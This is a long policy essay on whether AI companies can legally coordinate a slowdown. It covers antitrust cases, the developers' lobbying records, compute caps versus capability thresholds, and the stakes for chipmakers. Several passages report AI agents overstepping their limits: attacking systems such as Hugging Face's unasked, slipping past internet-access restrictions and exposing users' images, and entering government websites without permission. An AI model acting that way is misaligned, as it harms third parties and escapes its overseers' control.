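Even if four developers would each gain $35 billion from a truce, arranging one themselves would be legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification.

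Agreements to limit output usually belong to that second group. As Felstead explains, the Supreme Court said so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football. The Court still weighed the justifications for the limits, because teams must agree on some things to have a league, but it ruled against them. AI developers could ask for the same treatment, but they would have a harder time explaining why their product requires an agreement, since each already makes it alone.

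Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would first have to consider the risk of years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can win three times what they lost, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

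The companies' legal risk depends on how they arrange a pause. Felstead assesses this risk for a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest version. A third option, with risk between these two, is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

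A pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other, allow inspections and punish cheating, but each of these measures also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information as concerns. Companies that agreed on a growth cap would have to tell each other a good deal about their future plans, and could use what they learned to compete less in other ways.

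The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, four paying subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They argue this makes subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They seek treble damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

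Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the evidence in the case is almost entirely public. Amodei wrote in an essay that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

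The plaintiffs' case looks weakest on whether the companies agreed to slow down at all. None of the quoted statements specifies a rate of progress, and companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to train smaller models. But the suit shows how little it takes to be sued, and an executive who publicly welcomes a competitor's proposal for a slowdown may be giving plaintiffs evidence.

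### Safe harbors and joint lobbying

Felstead proposes several safe harbors, which are rules that protect specified conduct from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit plaintiffs to their actual damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to cover restrictions that are demonstrably linked to a safety risk, limited in time and subject to review. Companies could still be sued, but they would have a better chance of defending themselves and would risk smaller damages.

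A second precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI would let developers warn each other about dangerous behavior in their models. It would not let them agree on how fast to grow their compute unless Congress went further than it did in the 2015 act.

Government agencies could act sooner than Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a joint inquiry into such collaboration. The agencies could issue new guidelines explaining when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which would give its view of a specific plan. Neither step would fully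 protect a slowdown, because private plaintiffs and the states would not be bound by the guidelines or the review.

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller may well be right about testing and research, but an agreement to limit growth is harder to fit into existing law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

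Companies have far more freedom to ask the government for a limit together than to agree on one among themselves. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had campaigned jointly for laws to restrict trucking. The Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence legislation, even when they are meant to harm competitors. Under this principle, now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, the leading developers could lobby together for an own-base cap that would shut out every entrant.

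The protection covers asking the government for a limit, but it ends if the companies start to carry out the limit themselves. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers wanted a change in the law, but they used a boycott to seek it. Developers that stopped training together to put pressure on Congress would risk the same result. The subscribers in *Buist* accept this distinction. According to the Associated Press, they don't object to the companies' requests for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

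If Congress required every developer to stay below a limit, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Is pacing a cartel?

David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would protect the companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse", though they also suggest a way to conduct safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

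The charge has some economic basis. In the Tullock example, the firms gain by spending less on improving their products, and their customers wait longer for better ones. A cartel that limited research would have the same effect. The developers' motives don't change this, since each of the four companies would save $35 billion whether or not it was sincerely worried about a disaster.

Supporters of a cap can reply that competitors who agree in private will choose the limit that suits them, while a legislature can choose one for reasons of safety, hear from customers and startups, and repeal it if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. It can design the cap so that trailing companies catch up, or auction allowances and give the public much of the money that the companies would have saved. It can also keep the ban on price-fixing and have inspectors collect each company's plans so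 that the companies never see each other's.

A public rule can still do harm. Private cartels tend to fall apart because their members cheat and new firms enter, but a law can stop both. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, kept new firms out of the American airline industry. A badly designed cap could therefore protect the leading developers better than any secret agreement. The reply is convincing only if the companies don't control the cap's limit and entry rules.

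An antitrust exemption falls between the two. The government would permit the agreement, but unless it attached conditions, the companies would still choose the limit and decide who had to follow it. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration was not persuaded, as the headline shows.

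Some legislators have been more willing. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill. Felstead, who wants developers to be able to coordinate, opposes a general exemption and would attach conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. An exemption for sharing test results would give the companies little opportunity to act as a cartel, but one that let them set each other's compute growth would give them the power that Sacks and Ferguson are worried about, even if they meant to use it only for safety.

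## What leading developers have asked for, opposed and paid for

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to slow frontier AI development, and each has held back work on one of its own models. Neither has said how fast its own compute should grow. Their requests still offer some evidence of their motives, because a company that wants to exclude rivals would ask for different rules than one protecting its data-center contracts. It matters whether each requested rule would bind the company asking for it and whether it would limit compute.

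### State laws and federal preemption

The first serious test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill used compute only to determine which models it covered, so a developer that met the duties could have trained a model of any size. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August letter to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that regulation of frontier AI should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta also objected. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would probably have covered xAI.

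Anthropic first asked for amendments to the bill. It opposed letting the state sue developers over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and legislators cut back that power. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Newsom vetoed it.

A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder law on publishing safety protocols. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they followed federal or European arrangements. The law binds both companies and does not restrict their compute.

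The two companies differed more sharply over preemption, a federal law that stops states from making their own rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Three months later Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He has kept to that position. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

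Opposition to federal preemption of state laws is ambiguous evidence of whether a company wants to exclude rivals. Fifty sets of rules would burden a small developer more than a large one, so a company trying to keep others out might want states to stay active. But the state laws that Anthropic has backed mostly spare small developers. A company that hoped to write one convenient federal rule would also want that rule to override state laws, but Anthropic has asked that federal rules not do so.

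### Anthropic's June framework

In 2024 Anthropic resisted letting a state act before harm occurred, but in June 2026 it asked for the government to have that power. Under the framework that Amodei and Anthropic published, an agency could block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so a leading developer would pay more than a trailing one.

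The framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test covers well-funded entrants that have no customers yet, which a revenue threshold alone would miss. It also means that the framework would reach new competitors at about the time they became a serious challenge to Anthropic. They would face the same duties as Anthropic, with less revenue to pay for them.

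Compute is again used only to determine who must follow the rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute thresholds with ones based on what models can do. It reasoned that the compute needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall over time.

If better methods let developers build dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, a rule that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP will miss some of them. That is a good reason to distrust a fixed threshold. It is a weaker argument against a growth cap on the leading developers, because the cap would still slow them down.

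### The employees' letter

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by AI Futures Project. Altman and other AI leaders then said they supported pacing too, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

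Companies gave up nothing by endorsing the letter, because the signers asked for tools to be developed but did not yet ask anyone to use them. AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear in a country or worldwide. In that sense, a government could pace AI without limiting compute.

The letter is better evidence about the staff than about the companies. Many of the signers presumably own shares in their employers and would lose money if a slowdown hurt profits. Executives also need to recruit and keep these people, so even an executive who cared nothing about AI risk might endorse a slowdown that a thousand skilled employees wanted. The usual accounts of why executives favor pacing leave out this reason. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had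 won them over. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

### September

On September 11, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day.

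Amodei said he changed his mind about the speed of AI development because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Critics have noted that he changed his mind when Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares. The attack and the faster progress happened at the same time, so the timing alone can't show whether they or Anthropic's business position changed his mind.

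Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. In that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not say in his outline how to measure the rate of progress, so it is unclear whether the limits would apply to compute.

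Amodei also wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is close to the argument that companies could escape a costly race if a rule slowed them all. It also explains why Anthropic acted alone only on the step that did not slow it down.

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He accepted that shifting focus to safety would have a downside, but thought the shift worthwhile to maintain confidence in American developers (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). By September 15 he was saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*).

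Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Trent, a critic of Anthropic, thinks the plan would work as a moat. If so, three of the people it would put at a disadvantage were quick to welcome it. They may have agreed because the plan required little of them, since a company that gave evaluators access could still train as large a model as it could afford.

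### The November essays

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposed five elements for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and allow evaluators to be embedded in their operations. The law would also limit the speed at which AI improves AI and control the pace of frontier development.

Two of these ideas would restrict Anthropic more than its June framework, which let the government block the deployment of a model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as now also wanting a power to block internal training and internal use. The other idea, the speed limit, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen it.

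Amodei also wrote that AI companies should remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from liability would have asked for the opposite. Erick Erickson had criticized Amodei in September for leaving liability out.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a shorter essay a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough as their models passed certain levels of ability. According to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei worries mainly about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry mainly about how far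 ahead of people it gets.

The difference affects when each proposal would start to cost money. A waiting period would apply to Anthropic's next frontier model. A limit on superintelligence would apply only to systems far more capable than people, so OpenAI could support it now and keep building at full speed for some time. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on TechCrunch's account, reported that OpenAI's proposal also has no means of enforcement and no role for government. OpenAI suggested perplexity as a possible basis for the levels, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this measure is hard to compare between labs and doesn't fully reflect what models gain from reasoning at length.

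The two OpenAI executives said they wanted common standards because more cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and an unenforced rule doesn't solve it.

### Why thresholds instead of compute caps

For his fifth principle, Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. The choice between these limits matters a lot to companies that have already ordered their chips.

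The firm in the earlier example has contracted for 300 units of compute at a cost of $100 billion and plans to use half for training and research. If a law capped that work at 15% of its compute, the firm could use only 45 units for it instead of 150. It would have to find customers for the other 105 units, which cost $35 billion. Under a capability threshold, the firm could use all 150 units as planned until one of its models crossed the threshold and its safeguards fell short. Even then, the firm could use the chips for other models and would still have good reason to buy more.

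A strictly enforced threshold could still cost a developer more than a mild cap would, if the government blocked a model that had taken billions of dollars to train. But that loss is uncertain and in the future, and good safety work could avoid it. A company with contracts to honor and investors to reassure can accept that risk more easily than a cap that applies from the first day.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that thresholds of this kind are also easier to capture. They rely on safety cases, in which a company argues that its model won't cause harm or escape control. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Companies might then carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover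 also objects that this approach puts off slowing down until the danger is close.

A compute cap avoids much of this discretion, because an auditor can count the chips a company uses for research more easily than judge whether a model is safe. Someone still has to decide which research counts toward the cap.

People with no contracts to protect also disagree about which kind of limit is better. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) weighs a compute cap against a rule that makes developers do their AI research with older models. It rates the cap as about equally good or slightly better, and favors combining the two because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has lasting effects. The post is partly an answer to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, who would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. Hubinger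 has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. His employer may influence his view, but someone can fear AI and still prefer a rule that leaves compute alone.

Amodei's preference is consistent with both an honest view about what works and a wish to protect Anthropic's data-center commitments. His stated reason, that dangerous models will need less compute, is sound within limits, but it also supports the policy that is cheaper for a company in Anthropic's position.

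### The one compute limit Anthropic wants

Anthropic supports strict limits on compute in China. It argues that only a shortage of compute keeps Chinese labs from catching up, and it wants the US government to close the loopholes in its export controls. In November Amodei named three chip bills he would like Congress to pass: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

These controls would hold back Anthropic's rivals without restricting Anthropic's own purchases. Of all the company's requests, they best fit the entrenchment claim, and asking for them shows that Anthropic thinks limits on compute can be useful. Amodei justifies them by saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A company that wanted to be rid of Moonshot and DeepSeek would ask for the same controls, so the request alone doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

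Export controls are also part of Amodei's answer to the objection that a slowdown would let China win. He argues that American developers can slow down, voluntarily or by law, without that happening only while Chinese developers are short of chips. A company that wanted to exclude American rivals would gain little from the controls, since they don't restrict OpenAI's or Google's access to chips.

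### What the voluntary steps have cost

Since November 30, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its parameters, and that no incident had forced the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

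Lifland estimated the effects of these steps using AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this effect. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

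By comparison, Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap on research compute would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. All these figures are very uncertain and come from the same small organization, which favors compute caps. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so if growth were capped at 1.6-fold, a developer would be about eight and a half months behind the trend after one year, compared with the six weeks Anthropic has given up.

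The mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer so small that he was almost lost for words. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that models will take six more generations to reach dangerous capabilities. Even then, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

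Investors did not seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. They had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so other news may have helped. But shareholders probably would not have bid up the price if they had expected the waiting period to make Anthropic lose its lead.

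In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable model, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to 凤凰网, the decision followed a series of safety incidents. One agent found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. Others got into government websites without permission. A company in that position has legal and practical reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. The pause shows that OpenAI can halt its largest project when something goes wrong. Anthropic's delay probably had a much smaller effect, but it is better evidence that a developer is willing to slow down without being forced.

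Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has bought less compute. OpenAI has raised its spending plans, and Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity in the same quarter that Amodei called for a slowdown. In early November, one group calculated that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)).

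These purchases can be consistent with supporting a slowdown. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did, and a company that expects its rivals to continue has to keep buying. Much of the new capacity also serves customers. But the purchases mean that neither company is yet pacing itself as a growth cap would require, and each new contract gives the buyer more to lose if Congress adopts one.

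### Lobbying and election money

In Senate disclosures for 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $24 million. Companies don't have to divide these totals by issue, so the filings don't show how much any of them spent lobbying on compute limits.

Much larger sums have gone into elections. In August 2025, Brockman and the venture capital firm a16z were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend without limit). The network started with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Leading the Future campaigns for a single national AI policy and against candidates who favor strict state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety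 bill in New York. Meta set up its own super PACs the same year.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The group favors transparency rules and chip export controls, and opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes strong federal protections.

This spending is some evidence against the claim that AI regulation entrenches the leading developers. If regulation protected them, OpenAI's president and Meta would be paying to remove their own companies' protection. They may be misjudging their interests, or Brockman may be giving for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. More likely, they expect regulation to hurt them more than their rivals, or simply don't want it. Anthropic's donation fits its public positions, including the ones that would bind it. None of this spending concerned a cap on compute growth,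 which was not yet an issue when the donors committed the money.

Brockman's position is unclear. He helped fund a campaign against strict state rules in 2025, then signed an essay calling for limits on superintelligence in November 2026. He may have changed his mind after a year of serious incidents. Or he may have wanted all along for developers to agree on limits among themselves, without legislators, which is roughly what the essay proposed.

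### Which account fits which company

The table lists the main requests and actions, and leaves out statements of general support.

| Date | Company and position | Binds the company? | Limits compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | would have | no |
| 2024 | Anthropic cautiously backs the amended SB 1047 | would have | no |
| 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53 | yes | no |
| June 2026 | Anthropic asks for a power to block releases | yes | no, compute only decides who is covered |
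| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for evaluators | yes | no |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its top model | yes | for a time |
| November 2026 | Anthropic asks for a 60 to 90-day wait in law | yes | no |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | yes | only delays its use |
| November 2026 | Anthropic backs tighter chip export controls | no | yes, in China |
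| November 2026 | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | later, if at all | no |

Anthropic's domestic record doesn't fit the entrenchment claim well. The company has asked for powers that could stop its own training runs, wants states to stay free to go further and would keep its liability for harm. Its framework would burden Anthropic at least as heavily as its closest challengers. The record fits better with sincere concern or a wish to escape a race, but these motives are hard to tell apart because both lead a company to ask for strong rules for everyone while taking only small steps alone. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Sincere concern would become the better explanation if Anthropic extended its own wait from 14 days to the 60 it recommends for the law, without waiting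 for OpenAI to do the same.

Anthropic's need to protect its investments seems to affect which limits it asks for more than whether it asks for any. The limits it wants on itself would still let it buy and use all the chips it has ordered.

Protecting its investment is the motive that fits OpenAI's record over the longest period. The company opposed SB 1047, sought relief from state laws, and in 2026 supported a slowdown on terms that would not yet restrict it. Its statements about cautious companies falling behind also fit the explanation that it is racing competitors. The record fits poorly with a wish to use regulation to entrench its position, since a company with that aim would have supported SB 1047. OpenAI's pause is some evidence that it is concerned about risk, but the incidents that came before the pause weaken that evidence.

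Musk has backed limits for longer than either, though his company xAI has kept building. He signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause in the same month he founded xAI, supported SB 1047, and welcomed Amodei's essay. A company that is behind gains when the leaders slow down, so his record fits both commercial interest and worry about AI.

Google's leaders have said less, and a welcome from Hassabis does little to commit the company, which sells chips and cloud services. Meta's position is clearer. It was behind the leading developers and might have gained from a rule that held back only them, yet it objected to SB 1047 and paid for its own election campaigns. It apparently valued its freedom to spend more than any help in catching up.

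## Chipmakers and cloud providers as opponents of compute limits

When a cap saves developers money, the companies that sell them computing lose the same amount in revenue. In the earlier example of four equal developers, each spends $40 billion instead of $75 billion, so the sellers lose $140 billion in total. Shipbuilders were in a similar position when governments negotiated limits on their navies. But several of the largest sellers of computing also develop models or own part of a developer, so a cap could cost them money in one business and save it in another.

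### How much the sellers depend on AI spending

Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier and 93% of its total revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%, so each dollar of lost sales would cost it about 75 cents of gross profit.

The largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, accounted for $60.1 billion of those sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The two groups overlap because hyperscalers rent some of the smaller providers' capacity.

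Three direct customers supplied 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the half-year to July 26, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Nvidia doesn't name them, and a direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for someone else. There are no newer figures because Nvidia missed the deadline for its next quarterly filing, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). The company had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026) reports that its auditor's approval of those controls no longer holds. Its recent accounts therefore deserve some caution.

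Nvidia also has large purchase commitments of its own. Nvidia (2026) disclosed in a filing that it had promised its suppliers $279 billion by July, mostly for memory and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. By October the figure was $390 billion. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders, but a sudden cap could still leave it paying for parts it didn't need.

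Cloud providers measure future sales by backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for but the provider has not yet earned. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put the industry's backlog at more than $2 trillion in August, according to FactSet's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Amazon's share is roughly $578 billion. The contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google total about $960 billion, so two customers may account for nearly half the industry's backlog, though the figures differ in date and counting method.

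The minimum payments in these contracts would protect cloud providers at first, but they can collect only what their customers can pay. Oracle is especially exposed because it has no frontier models of its own that might benefit if OpenAI had to slow down.

### How each kind of limit would change demand for chips

Nvidia can't make as many chips as its customers want. Its CFO, Colette Kress, said customers' forecasts implied growth of about 100% in the next fiscal year, but that supply would limit it to about 70%. If sales this year are 100, demand next year is 200 and supply is 170. A limit on compute could therefore reduce demand by 15% before Nvidia sold fewer chips. The actual margin may be smaller, because buyers in a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need.

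The developer in the earlier example has 100 units of compute and plans to have 300 next year, so it needs to order 200 more. It uses half its compute for training and research and half for customers. Suppose developers like this one place half of all orders for Nvidia's chips, and the law takes effect before they order.

| Limit on these developers | Their new orders | Total demand | Nvidia's sales |
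|---|---|---|---|
| None | as planned | 200 | 170 |
| Cap on the largest training run | roughly as planned | about 200 | 170 |
| Training and research may grow 1.6-fold | 35% lower | 165 | 165 |
| Training and research limited to 15% of compute | 62% lower | 138 | 138 |
| All chips may grow 1.6-fold | 70% lower | 130 | 130 |
| Capability threshold that no model has crossed | as planned | 200 | 170 |

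A cap on the largest training runs would have little effect on chipmakers because their chips have other uses. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, describes the company's chips as "fungible" and says it can redeploy them to other customers. That flexibility appeals to lenders, but it also makes it harder to argue that a cap on training runs would ruin the industry.

A 1.6-fold cap on training and research would reduce Nvidia's sales by only 3%, but it would end the shortage, so Nvidia could no longer be certain of selling every chip it can make. The 15% limit would reduce sales much more. A developer that needs 150 units for customers could add only 26 for research, so it would order 76 new units instead of 200. The actual fall would probably be smaller, because the developer could raise its research allowance by finding more customers.

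Even under the cap on all chips for frontier developers, Nvidia would sell 30% more than this year. If that cap covered every buyer, its sales would fall by 40%. Chipmakers therefore have a strong interest in confining any limit on chips to a few named firms.

Chipmakers and cloud providers also have a stake in which developers a limit allows to grow. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, an own-base cap leaves the two with a combined 45 units of training compute after three years, while a common ceiling allows 82. The follower is also likely to be the better customer for Nvidia, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips and few smaller companies do. If Nvidia had to accept a cap, it should prefer one that lets followers catch up.

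### When scarcity helps the seller

Limits on how many chips may be made can push up their price, which could make up for the lost sales. Suppose Nvidia sets the price that earns it the most, and making one more chip costs 25% of that price, in line with its gross margin. Standard theory then gives the elasticity of demand, ε, as 1/0.75, or about 1.33, which means that a 1% rise in price loses about 1.33% of sales. If a quota cuts output by 20%, the price changes by a factor of

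0.8^(−1/ε) = 0.8^(−0.75) ≈ 1.18.

If a quota cut Nvidia's chip sales by a fifth and raised its prices by 18%, its gross profit would fall by less than 1%. Nvidia could even gain if the quota cut its rivals' output by more than its own.

Unlike a production limit, a limit on what buyers may do with chips reduces demand. If buyers want 20% fewer chips at every price, Nvidia's most profitable price stays the same and its gross profit falls by 20%. A chipmaker should therefore fight limits on training and research much harder than an equally large limit on production, provided the government gives out production permits for free. If the government auctions them, as in AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario, it collects much of the gain from the higher price that limited production causes.

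The present shortage also shows that the profit from scarcity can go to Nvidia's suppliers instead. Memory is one of the scarcest components, and its makers have raised their prices faster than Nvidia expected. Kress told investors in August that Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the end of its fiscal year, and the company kept that forecast in November.

Cloud providers that already own many chips could profit from a production quota, because chip rents would rise. They would lose from a cap on training and research, because developers would put their spare chips on the rental market. A provider with large unfinished data centers would probably dislike both. Kress expects the five largest hyperscalers to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

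### How Nvidia has responded to export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a compute limit that chipmakers have faced. After earlier controls banned its best chips from China, Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20, for Chinese buyers. In April 2025, the US government required a license for that chip too. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter to July 2025, although it sold about $650 million of the chips to a customer outside China.

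Nvidia's data-center chip sales to China were again "essentially nil" in the following quarter, Fortune reported in *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Large orders never arrived because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to a summary by VectorShift. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the market the company was missing was worth about $50 billion a year.

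The government later licensed some sales of the H200, an older but stronger chip. Those sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or under $900 million, and earned lower margins than its other products. Nvidia's forecasts exclude data-center computing sales to China.

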